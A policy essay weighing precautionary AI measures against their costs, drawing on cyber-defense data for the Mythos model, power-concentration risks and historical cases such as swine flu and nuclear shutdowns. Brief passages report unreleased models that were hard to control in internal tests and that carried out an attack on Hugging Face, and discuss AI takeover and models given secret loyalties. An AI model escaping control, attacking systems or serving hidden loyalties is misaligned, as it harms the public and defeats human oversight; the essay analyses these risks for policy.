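*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software vulnerabilities to compare 13 American organisations that had access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic does not allow to use its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on these organisations' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, but about two and a half times as many in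 other companies' software.

The number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month did not change, even though disclosures more than doubled. The share they exploited fell by about two thirds, but only because there were more disclosures. Mosk's result is therefore good evidence that disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that Glasswing prevented attacks. Mosk also cannot tell whether users installed the fixes, and the comparison shows what defenders gained from having Mythos rather than what they gained from keeping it away from others.

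Open-source software did much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 findings, but its public register listed 7,349. Of those, 5,276 were real and distinct vulnerabilities, and the register marked 217 as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

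Garrity's count may miss some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The difference from Mosk's findings still makes sense, because large companies pay people to repair their own code, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to send its reports more slowly. A few months were enough to help well-staffed companies, but hiring and organising people to fix everyone else's software takes longer. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

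The head start may also have been smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests. But on one test of writing working exploits, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

Open models caught up about as fast as predicted. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted in April that defenders had about six months before open models matched the leading ones at finding bugs. GLM-5.3 came out less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks it reached Mythos's level.

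Lambert at first concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed. By the end of that month he still largely held his view, but nervously, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because defenders with better tools also disclose more flaws. The earlier calm doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary either, since Glasswing's partners had by then spent months repairing their software.

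Finding and fixing a security flaw early doesn't protect users until they receive the update. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For six releases, the model turned those fixes into working attacks at a cost of about $1,000 each. Faster updates would shorten the time users are exposed, whoever has the most capable model.

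### Which measures carry which costs

Many of the costs Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply only weakly, or not at all, to some hedges. The table sorts these costs by the kind of measure that would cause them if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

| Cost | Spending on defences | Rules for a few large developers | Broad limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, staff and political attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
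| Delayed benefits | Little | Only if the rules delay development or release | Yes |
| Less freedom | Little beyond taxation | For a few companies | For everyone who might use the model |
| Enforcement that must keep tightening | No | Possibly, as training gets cheaper | Yes |
| Reliance on a few models | No | Possibly, if the rules deter new companies | Yes |
| Less outside research and fewer tools for defenders | No | Little, if outsiders keep their access | Yes |

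Alexander argues that treaties and rules for corporations involve fewer trade-offs than bans on open models, and might even improve the position of open-source developers. He is right about most of the drawbacks in the table, but these measures differ greatly in how long they could delay benefits. An executive order of 2 June provides for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, which might delay users' access by a month. A treaty in which the United States and China both agreed to slow AI development could delay benefits for much longer, and for people who had no say in it.

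The break-even formula shows when a narrower measure is the better choice for a policymaker who doubts that a fast takeoff is likely. The expensive but very useful hedge in the earlier example lost 25 units in a normal world and gained 60 in a fast takeoff, so it broke even if the probability of a fast takeoff was about 29 per cent. If a rule for the largest developers avoids 15 of those 25 units and keeps two thirds of the benefit, it loses 10 and gains 40, so it breaks even at 20 per cent.

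At that lower cost, the narrower rule has the lower threshold if it keeps more than 40 per cent of the benefit. It would probably keep that much if, as Alexander expects, AI inside large companies becomes dangerous long before open models do. If the main danger came from attackers using open models, the narrower rule might keep much less, because it leaves those models alone.

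## Checking which policies concentrate power

A rule for the largest developers is less burdensome than a broad ban, but it still leaves the most capable AI with those companies and the officials who supervise them. If AI became powerful enough, a few people in either group might use it to take over a country and rule it permanently. Supporters of restrictions more often worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. But a permanent human dictatorship would also be a catastrophe, and a careless attempt to prevent an AI takeover could cause one.

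Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power, because the company where a fast takeoff began might pull far ahead of everyone else. The risk of concentrated power therefore belongs on both sides of the comparison. In the break-even formula, B is lower for a hedge that would help someone seize power during a fast takeoff, and higher for one that would stop a runaway company from doing so. If officials would abuse the hedge even in a normal world, that harm belongs in C.

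### How AI could make power permanent

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can ignore orders or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could end this dependence, because a ruler with loyal automated soldiers, police and administrators would need far fewer human supporters. Automation could also make coups easier, because someone might gain command of an automated army through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions an insider had slipped in. That person could be a foreign enemy, an employee of the company that built the army, or a leader already in office.

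Wealth could concentrate as well. If AI replaces most labour, income will go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and other people will find it much harder to catch up through work. A lead can also widen even when both economies follow the same growth path. Suppose one economy is always a year behind another. If both double in size every year, the leader is always twice as large. If each instead doubles in its first year, quadruples in its second and grows eightfold in its third, the leader goes from twice the follower's size to eight times. The leader could then secure scarce minerals, sites for power stations and patents before others could compete for them.

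Human supporters also lose faith, retire and die, whereas a regime could keep copying the same values into its AI systems for centuries. A society might never recover from such a regime.

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, and the Institute for Progress calls the risk of concentrated power speculative. It does point to many companies that have used power imbalances to cause widespread harm. If AI is a normal technology, voters, courts and rival companies should have time to respond, but a government that had acquired sweeping powers over AI would still have them.

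A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and administration while they pushed aside the humans most likely to notice it misbehaving.

### Restrictions that leave a few people in control

Some American proposals would give officials a direct say in which models people can use. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

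Either power might stop a dangerous model, but an official could also use it to punish a company over something unrelated. A company that needs permission for every release also has a strong reason to please whoever grants it.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic this year gives some idea of how that could happen. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

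Two courts then reached different results under different laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge found one designation unlawful retaliation. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive if it might alter its product to deny the customer a function. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

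Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

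In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI. They add that AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so governments could keep accumulating powers of this kind. The designation is a fair example, but the Pentagon was also worried about concentrated power. It feared that a private company could change Claude's behaviour and so decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. The label bars Anthropic's products from Defense Department work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from selling Claude to everyone else.

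The dispute is stronger evidence that officials can use a broad power beyond its intended purpose. Hegseth used a 2018 procurement law that, Henderson concluded, was never meant to apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. The courts did provide a check, but the appeals court didn't rule until nearly seven months after Hegseth's decision. That is more than a third of the time between automated coding and superintelligence in the slowed version of *AI 2027*.

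### The debate over a single Western project

A government could go much further than licensing and combine all Western development of AGI in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the effects. Western companies would no longer race each other, so they might take more care. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could use the government's best security. Supporters can add that every independent project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned system.

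Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that these benefits would be large. Regulation could restrain a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and want to look responsible. Combining the West's computing power might lengthen its lead over China and leave time for a pause. But China might centralise its own development in response, try harder to steal the model, or even blockade Taiwan to slow American development. American politicians might also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment if they had set up the project to beat China.

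It is clearer that the project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its leaders could more easily give the models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve particular people. As safeguards, the project's designers could let many companies adapt and sell the models, or forbid the project to invest in media companies or lobby politicians. However, with no rivals threatening its survival, the project would have to offer good products only as long as its rules required it, and its leaders might change the rules.

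Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain. Someone more worried about a fast takeoff could reasonably disagree. Forethought expects such a project to be bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, which might reduce the United States' lead but would also give everyone more time.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose a fast takeoff brings a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 2 per cent chance that people use AI to seize power, and that either would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A single project that cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 7 per cent reduces the expected loss by 30 units, but if it also raises the chance of a human seizure to 6 per cent, it adds 40. Its B is then −10, so no probability of a fast takeoff can justify it.

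If good safeguards keep the chance of a human seizure of power to 3 per cent, B is +20. B also depends on how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other. For someone who thinks a human dictatorship would be half as bad as an AI takeover, B is +10 even with the weak safeguards.

Several governments could instead run a project together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. The partners could watch each other, which might make it harder to install a secret loyalty in the models. They would still need to agree on who could give the models orders and what would happen if one partner tried to take over.

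### Developers that pull ahead and keep their best models

Power could concentrate even if a government rejected licences and state projects. The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to the public. Suppose a company is three months ahead when automation makes its research four times as fast, and its nearest rival takes a year to reach the same speed. In that year the company makes four years' worth of progress at the old pace while the rival makes one, so the lead grows from three months to three years and three months.

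The rival might catch up sooner by hiring the leader's staff, working out its methods or stealing its model. Kapoor and Narayanan expect any lead to be short, since open models have trailed closed ones by only months. But that comparison is between released models. Outsiders can train their own systems on a released model's answers (distillation), and they can't do this with a model they have no access to.

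In November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, bases this account on more than two dozen sources. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. One suggestion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

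These employees are worried about safety, and nothing in Mills's account suggests that either company is holding models back to gain power. But holding them back could still concentrate power. A company could profit from its lead while outsiders saw only the products and couldn't test the model behind them. It might also gain an advantage in cyber operations or political persuasion that neither the public nor the government knew about.

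Keeping a model internal doesn't necessarily prevent an AI takeover either. Unreleased models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The policy does more to stop criminals from using the model than to protect anyone from the model or the people who run it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that a company gains power by using AI in the outside world, where customers, competitors and regulators can respond. Their responses would help against a company that tried to dominate an industry, since it would have to sell something. They would help much less against a covert cyberattack, or against a leader who had already put the company's models in charge of an army.

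### Who controls AI under four designs

Licensing, a state project, transparency requirements and open release give control to different parties. The table compares the basic form of each policy, without special safeguards.

| Design | Who gains control | Who can check them | Whether the power lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release licensing | The licensing agency and the companies it approves | Courts and legislators, if the agency publishes its criteria and reasons | Only if the law has an expiry date |
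| Centralised state project | Political leaders and the project's managers | Legislators and inspectors, but no Western rival | Probably not, since its leaders could resist closure |
| Transparency duties on large developers | Developers keep their existing control, and officials gain information | Officials, outside researchers, journalists and rivals | The duties can expire, but the developers' power remains |
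| Wide release of open models | Anyone with enough computing power to use them | Nobody can supervise every user | Nobody can recall the models |

Supporters of pre-release licensing could easily miss that it gives a company another reason to keep a model to itself if the company needs permission to release the model but not to use it internally. Misuse by outsiders might fall while the gap in power between the company and everyone else grew.

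One response is to make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, says in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that this is more practical than a ban on recursive self-improvement, at least in principle. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. The rule may not restrain a company that makes those decisions itself, but letting one agency make them in secret would give officials a veto over the country's most important research. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would limit that veto, though a court would have to hear appeals much faster than it heard Anthropic's.

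Transparency duties give officials less power to abuse. A House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also ban states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. This ban would shift authority to the federal government, although Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators to share it. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

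Open release takes control away from both companies and officials, but it doesn't make everyone equally powerful. A company with a hundred times as much computing power can run far more copies of the same open model. A small group can also use a powerful open model to disrupt communications or infrastructure, and so attempt a coup with fewer helpers than before. Open release therefore protects people more reliably from a monopoly than from every attempt to seize power.

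### Measures that reduce both risks

Disclosure of what companies' internal models can do helps guard against both AI takeover and human takeover. It could alert outsiders that a model had become hard to control or that one developer was pulling far ahead. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps with both, since an employee might be the first to notice an escaped model or a secret loyalty. The Institute for Progress recommends laws on disclosure, whistleblower protection, and transparency about how developers intend their models to behave. One of its tests for any new policy is whether it avoids creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

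These measures only provide information, and someone still has to be able to act on it. A developer could publish a reassuring account of its model's intended behaviour while hiding a loyalty in the model. Independent auditors would therefore need access to internal models. More than one body should be able to appoint these auditors, so that neither the company nor the president could choose a friendly one.

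Other hedges reduce one risk but increase the other. A single state project might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, but it would be an obvious prize for anyone who wanted to seize power. Open release makes a monopoly less likely, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is out. The Institute for Progress also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. The extra time might help the United States manage the risks of automated research, but the controls would leave more of the world's computing power in one country.

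A government can restrict one thing while dispersing another, so "restrict or disperse" is too coarse a choice. It might require strong protection for model weights and also require several independent groups to inspect the models. A company might keep its weights secret but sell access to thousands of competing businesses. A government could also permit every open release while one company came to own most of the data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. Governments could do both without requiring anyone to publish a model's weights.

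## Past cases of acting too early and too late on technology

Governments have acted against dangers that never appeared and failed to act on others for decades after the first warnings. The argument for hedging against a fast takeoff assumes that acting too early does little harm and is easy to undo, while acting too late is ruinous. For some earlier technologies, the harm from these mistakes has been measured and can be compared with that assumption.

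The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the agency's closing chapter, explains that for each case in the first volume, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. All 14 hazards in that volume, including radiation and asbestos, were false negatives, meaning that someone gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. Cases chosen this way can show how underreaction happens but not how common it is. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of overreaction, but they received none they thought suitable and left the subject out.

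### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a handful of books and authors critical of health scares.

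They counted a case as a regulatory false positive if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant at least 67 per cent, on a scale borrowed from climate science. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but a decision to study the risk further did not. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

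| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did nothing | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
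| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false positives were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of false positives is misplaced.

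Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but the 88 are complaints that critics had published, not a sample of precautionary regulations, so the figure does not show how often precaution is a mistake. The share of false positives also depends on the 32 uncertain cases. Among the 64 cases in which the danger was real, absent or uncertain, it would be about 6 per cent (4 cases) if all 32 turned out to be real risks, and 56 per cent (36 cases) if all 32 turned out to be harmless.

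Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the journal article on which the review is based for labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the article treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Such criteria can lead researchers to count a false alarm as a real risk, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that their sorting involved judgement and that other researchers might count differently, but they remain confident that the true number of false alarms is small.

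A policymaker weighing a hedge also needs to know whether each response was worth its cost, which the review did not try to measure. A precaution can be worth taking even if the danger never arrives, and governments can spend far too much on real dangers. Hansen and Tickner did not count nuclear power as a false positive, partly because reactors do have accidents and produce dangerous waste, but closing a reactor could still kill more people than it saves. Individual cases with measured costs are therefore more useful than the overall count.

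### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976 the American Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a new influenza virus in samples from Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The new virus had killed one recruit and infected more than 200, although *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, an insider's account, notes that the illness was otherwise mild. People under 50 had no antibodies to it.

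David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended that the government offer vaccination to the whole population. He made the asymmetric-cost argument in his memo of 13 March, writing that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Lead time was also a problem. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they had slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not have resumed production for several months.

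President Gerald Ford accepted the recommendation on 24 March, and later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but the virus did not reappear anywhere. Officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases, although later studies disagreed about the size of the risk. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* reports 25 deaths among the people who developed the syndrome.

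Hansen and Tickner put federal spending at over $100 million and state and local spending at $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the settlements and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The total was about $225 million, compared with the $135 million Ford had asked Congress for.

Even so, the decision to prepare was defensible. The 1968 influenza pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, it would have broken even at a pandemic probability of about 7 per cent at the planned cost, or about 12 per cent at the actual cost. Experts in March 1976 had reasonable grounds for thinking a pandemic was more likely than that, because in their experience every new strain of influenza had caused a major epidemic.

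The government's handling of later evidence is harder to defend. The day-by-day chronology in Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) shows that people repeatedly suggested a smaller commitment. In March, the day before their advisory committee met, CDC staff discussed making the vaccine and storing it. A regional health official raised the idea again in April, and Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, did so publicly in May. By then British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. On 1 July one of the CDC's assistant directors said there was no reason to fear a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

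Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept most of the protection while postponing the injections, which could not be undone. Sencer objected, with some justification, that people would fall ill while waiting for the vaccine to be distributed. At the pace the campaign achieved, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken about 44 weeks. But that was a reason to improve distribution, and officials gave stockpiling too little attention. Sencer and Millar concede that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

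They still believe that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and they call the risk of unnecessary spending minimal. That assessment covers only the programme's direct cost, not the injuries or the public trust that Neustadt and Fineberg say health authorities progressively lost. According to Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the backlash against influenza vaccination lasted, although nobody seems to have measured how many people later went unvaccinated because of it.

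### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan. Japan had taken all its reactors offline by May 2012. Germany, which had suffered no accident, closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and planned to close the rest.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity became more expensive, and people used less of it, including for heating in cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) estimate that the higher prices probably caused more deaths nationwide within four years than the accident did. They attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation.

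This result compares the shutdown with an accident that had already happened, but the shutdown could only prevent future ones. It should be compared with the deaths that further accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running. Nobody can observe that number. It was probably small in most years, but Japan had just learned that its safety checks were poor. They may still be poor at some plants. Nippon.com reports in *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) that it emerged in January 2026 that the operator of the Hamaoka plant had falsified data about earthquake resistance, and that in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there.

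Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, compare the cost of closing Germany's reactors with the risk of an accident. They trained a machine learning model on data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019, and used it to predict each plant's hourly output if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even though Germany was building renewables quickly. They estimate the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because the extra air pollution shortened people's lives. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefits of the phase-out exceeded its costs.

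The range is wide, and the researchers' earlier estimate was higher. They had put the cost at $12.2 billion and the extra deaths at more than 1,000 per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Even at the lower end of the later range, the policy would cost €30 billion over ten years.

Hansen and Tickner expect regulators to catch overregulation quickly, but German voters did not see the nuclear phase-out as a mistake, and 81 per cent of them supported it in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. The European Environment Agency argues that, for precaution in general, the reverse is true, because the costs of prevention are usually visible and the costs of inaction are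 diffuse. Which costs are easier to see evidently varies from case to case. A mistake can last a long time if its victims are hard to identify, whether the mistake is too much caution or too little.

Japan was also better able to reverse its shutdown than Germany. It kept many of its reactors and had restarted 15 of its original 54 by this year. Its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted a reactor in January after 13 years and 10 months. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, reports that Japan needed the power during a global oil crisis but still has no permanent place for its nuclear waste. Germany has closed all 17 of the reactors it was running in early 2011, and operators are dismantling them. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* calls the emissions and illnesses from this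 policy avoidable.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

American officials in the 1990s feared that criminals and foreign enemies would use strong encryption to hide their messages. The government classed encryption software as a weapon under export rules and proposed that companies give officials a built-in way to read private communications. It also opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released a free encryption program. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts to show how hard it would be to contain.

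Kapoor and Narayanan, in their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the US export controls on encryption as a warning about extraordinary intervention. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The essay doesn't estimate what the controls cost while they were in force, and such an estimate would be hard to make because American companies could use strong encryption at home throughout.

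The officials were right that encryption posed a danger, since criminals do use it, but they underestimated how much everyone else would come to depend on it. Some effects of the controls also outlasted them. To comply, companies had shipped deliberately weakened versions of their software abroad. In 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys those versions used, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

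### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors described the harm its dust did to workers. Britain introduced dust controls in asbestos factories in the early 1930s. By 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. According to one Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and €19 billion in compensation and building costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

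The case of leaded petrol, covered in its own chapter of the agency's second volume, is less simple because the American authorities reacted at first. Companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated.

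The committee examined drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next few decades the industry paid for most of the research, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as drivers switched to unleaded fuel and manufacturers removed lead from other products. This drop shows how much of the exposure governments could have prevented.

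The 1925 pause in leaded gasoline sales failed because the committee looked for sudden poisoning and had too little time to detect the slow damage that lead does to children's brains. A temporary halt protects people only if investigators who do not depend on the industry for money use it to study the danger that matters.

### Y2K and the recombinant DNA pause

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. When 2000 arrived, there were only scattered failures. Some people concluded that the engineers had succeeded, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

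The Y2K fault was real. Engineers found it in program after program and could make systems fail by setting their clocks forward. People disagree about how bad the failures would have been and whether it would have been cheaper to fix the less important systems after they broke. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and other countries that prepared late and spent little also had few problems, which is some evidence that the richest countries overspent. But those countries relied less on old computer systems, and they benefited from corrected software that companies elsewhere had already paid for.

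The recombinant DNA dispute had a clearer ending. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because a modified bacterium might spread a new disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, and no epidemic followed.

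Some participants came to think that the pause had been unnecessary. American researchers also tested the danger directly by putting the genes of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria. The modified bacteria were far less dangerous to mice than the virus itself. Such an experiment is much better evidence of safety than the absence of an epidemic, because there would have been no epidemic if the technology was harmless or if the safety rules worked.

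A simple calculation shows how little people can learn from a disaster that does not happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would certainly cause a disaster if nobody acted. Suppose too that the precaution works 80 per cent of the time. If no disaster follows, the probability that the danger was real falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

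If the precaution works only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. We therefore learn least from a quiet outcome when the precaution was effective. This is why nobody seriously disputes the swine flu case. Fewer than a quarter of Americans received the vaccine, and the virus also did not spread in countries without mass vaccination, so the campaign cannot have stopped it.

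Governments that prepare for a fast takeoff will face the same difficulty if none comes. People could say that slower research or better safeguards prevented it, or that it was never going to happen. The same argument applies to resilience, since a hospital that repels every attack looks much like one that nobody attacked.

### How costly and reversible the responses were

The table lists the cases together, but their losses are not directly comparable because some are measured in money and others in deaths, and they cover different periods and populations.

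| Case | Early evidence | Response | Known cost | What people could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A new virus infected more than 200 recruits | Vaccination of about 45 million Americans | About $225 million; roughly 450 cases of nerve disease and 25 reported deaths | The programme, but not the injuries |
| Japan's reactors, 2011 | Three meltdowns | Closure of every reactor for a time | Probably more deaths in four years than the accident caused | 15 reactors have restarted |
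| Germany's reactors, 2011 | The same accident | Permanent closure | €3 billion to €8 billion a year | Almost nothing |
| Encryption, 1990s | Criminals could hide messages | Export controls and an attempt to secure official access | No good estimate | The law, but weak keys remained in use for years |
| Asbestos, from 1898 | Injured factory workers | Partial rules, then a British ban in 1999 | About 34,000 victims and €19 billion from 28 years' delay in the Netherlands | Future use, but not past exposure |
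| Leaded petrol, from 1924 | Fatal poisoning of workers | A short pause, then sales for about 70 years in the United States | Widespread harm to children's development | Most of the exposure, but not the damage |
| Y2K, disputed | A software fault that engineers could reproduce | Worldwide repairs | $300 billion to $600 billion | None of the spending |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75, disputed | A plausible danger but no known case | A pause of about seven months on some experiments | Delayed research, with no good estimate | Nearly everything |

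These cases weaken the premise that needless preparation does little harm and that governments can undo it, because Germany's precaution led to 1,100 extra deaths a year. If that rate had continued for 30 years, the total would have been 33,000, about the same as the number of Dutch asbestos victims. The asbestos delay was still much worse in proportion, because Germany has nearly five times as many people and its coal plants will not run at the same rate for 30 years.

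The harm from overreaction seems to depend heavily on the available alternatives. Hansen and Tickner note that the mistaken rules on saccharin and food irradiation did limited harm because people had other sweeteners and ways to keep food clean. Germany closed reactors that were already supplying electricity and burned more coal instead. In 1974, scientists paused experiments that no patient or factory yet relied on.

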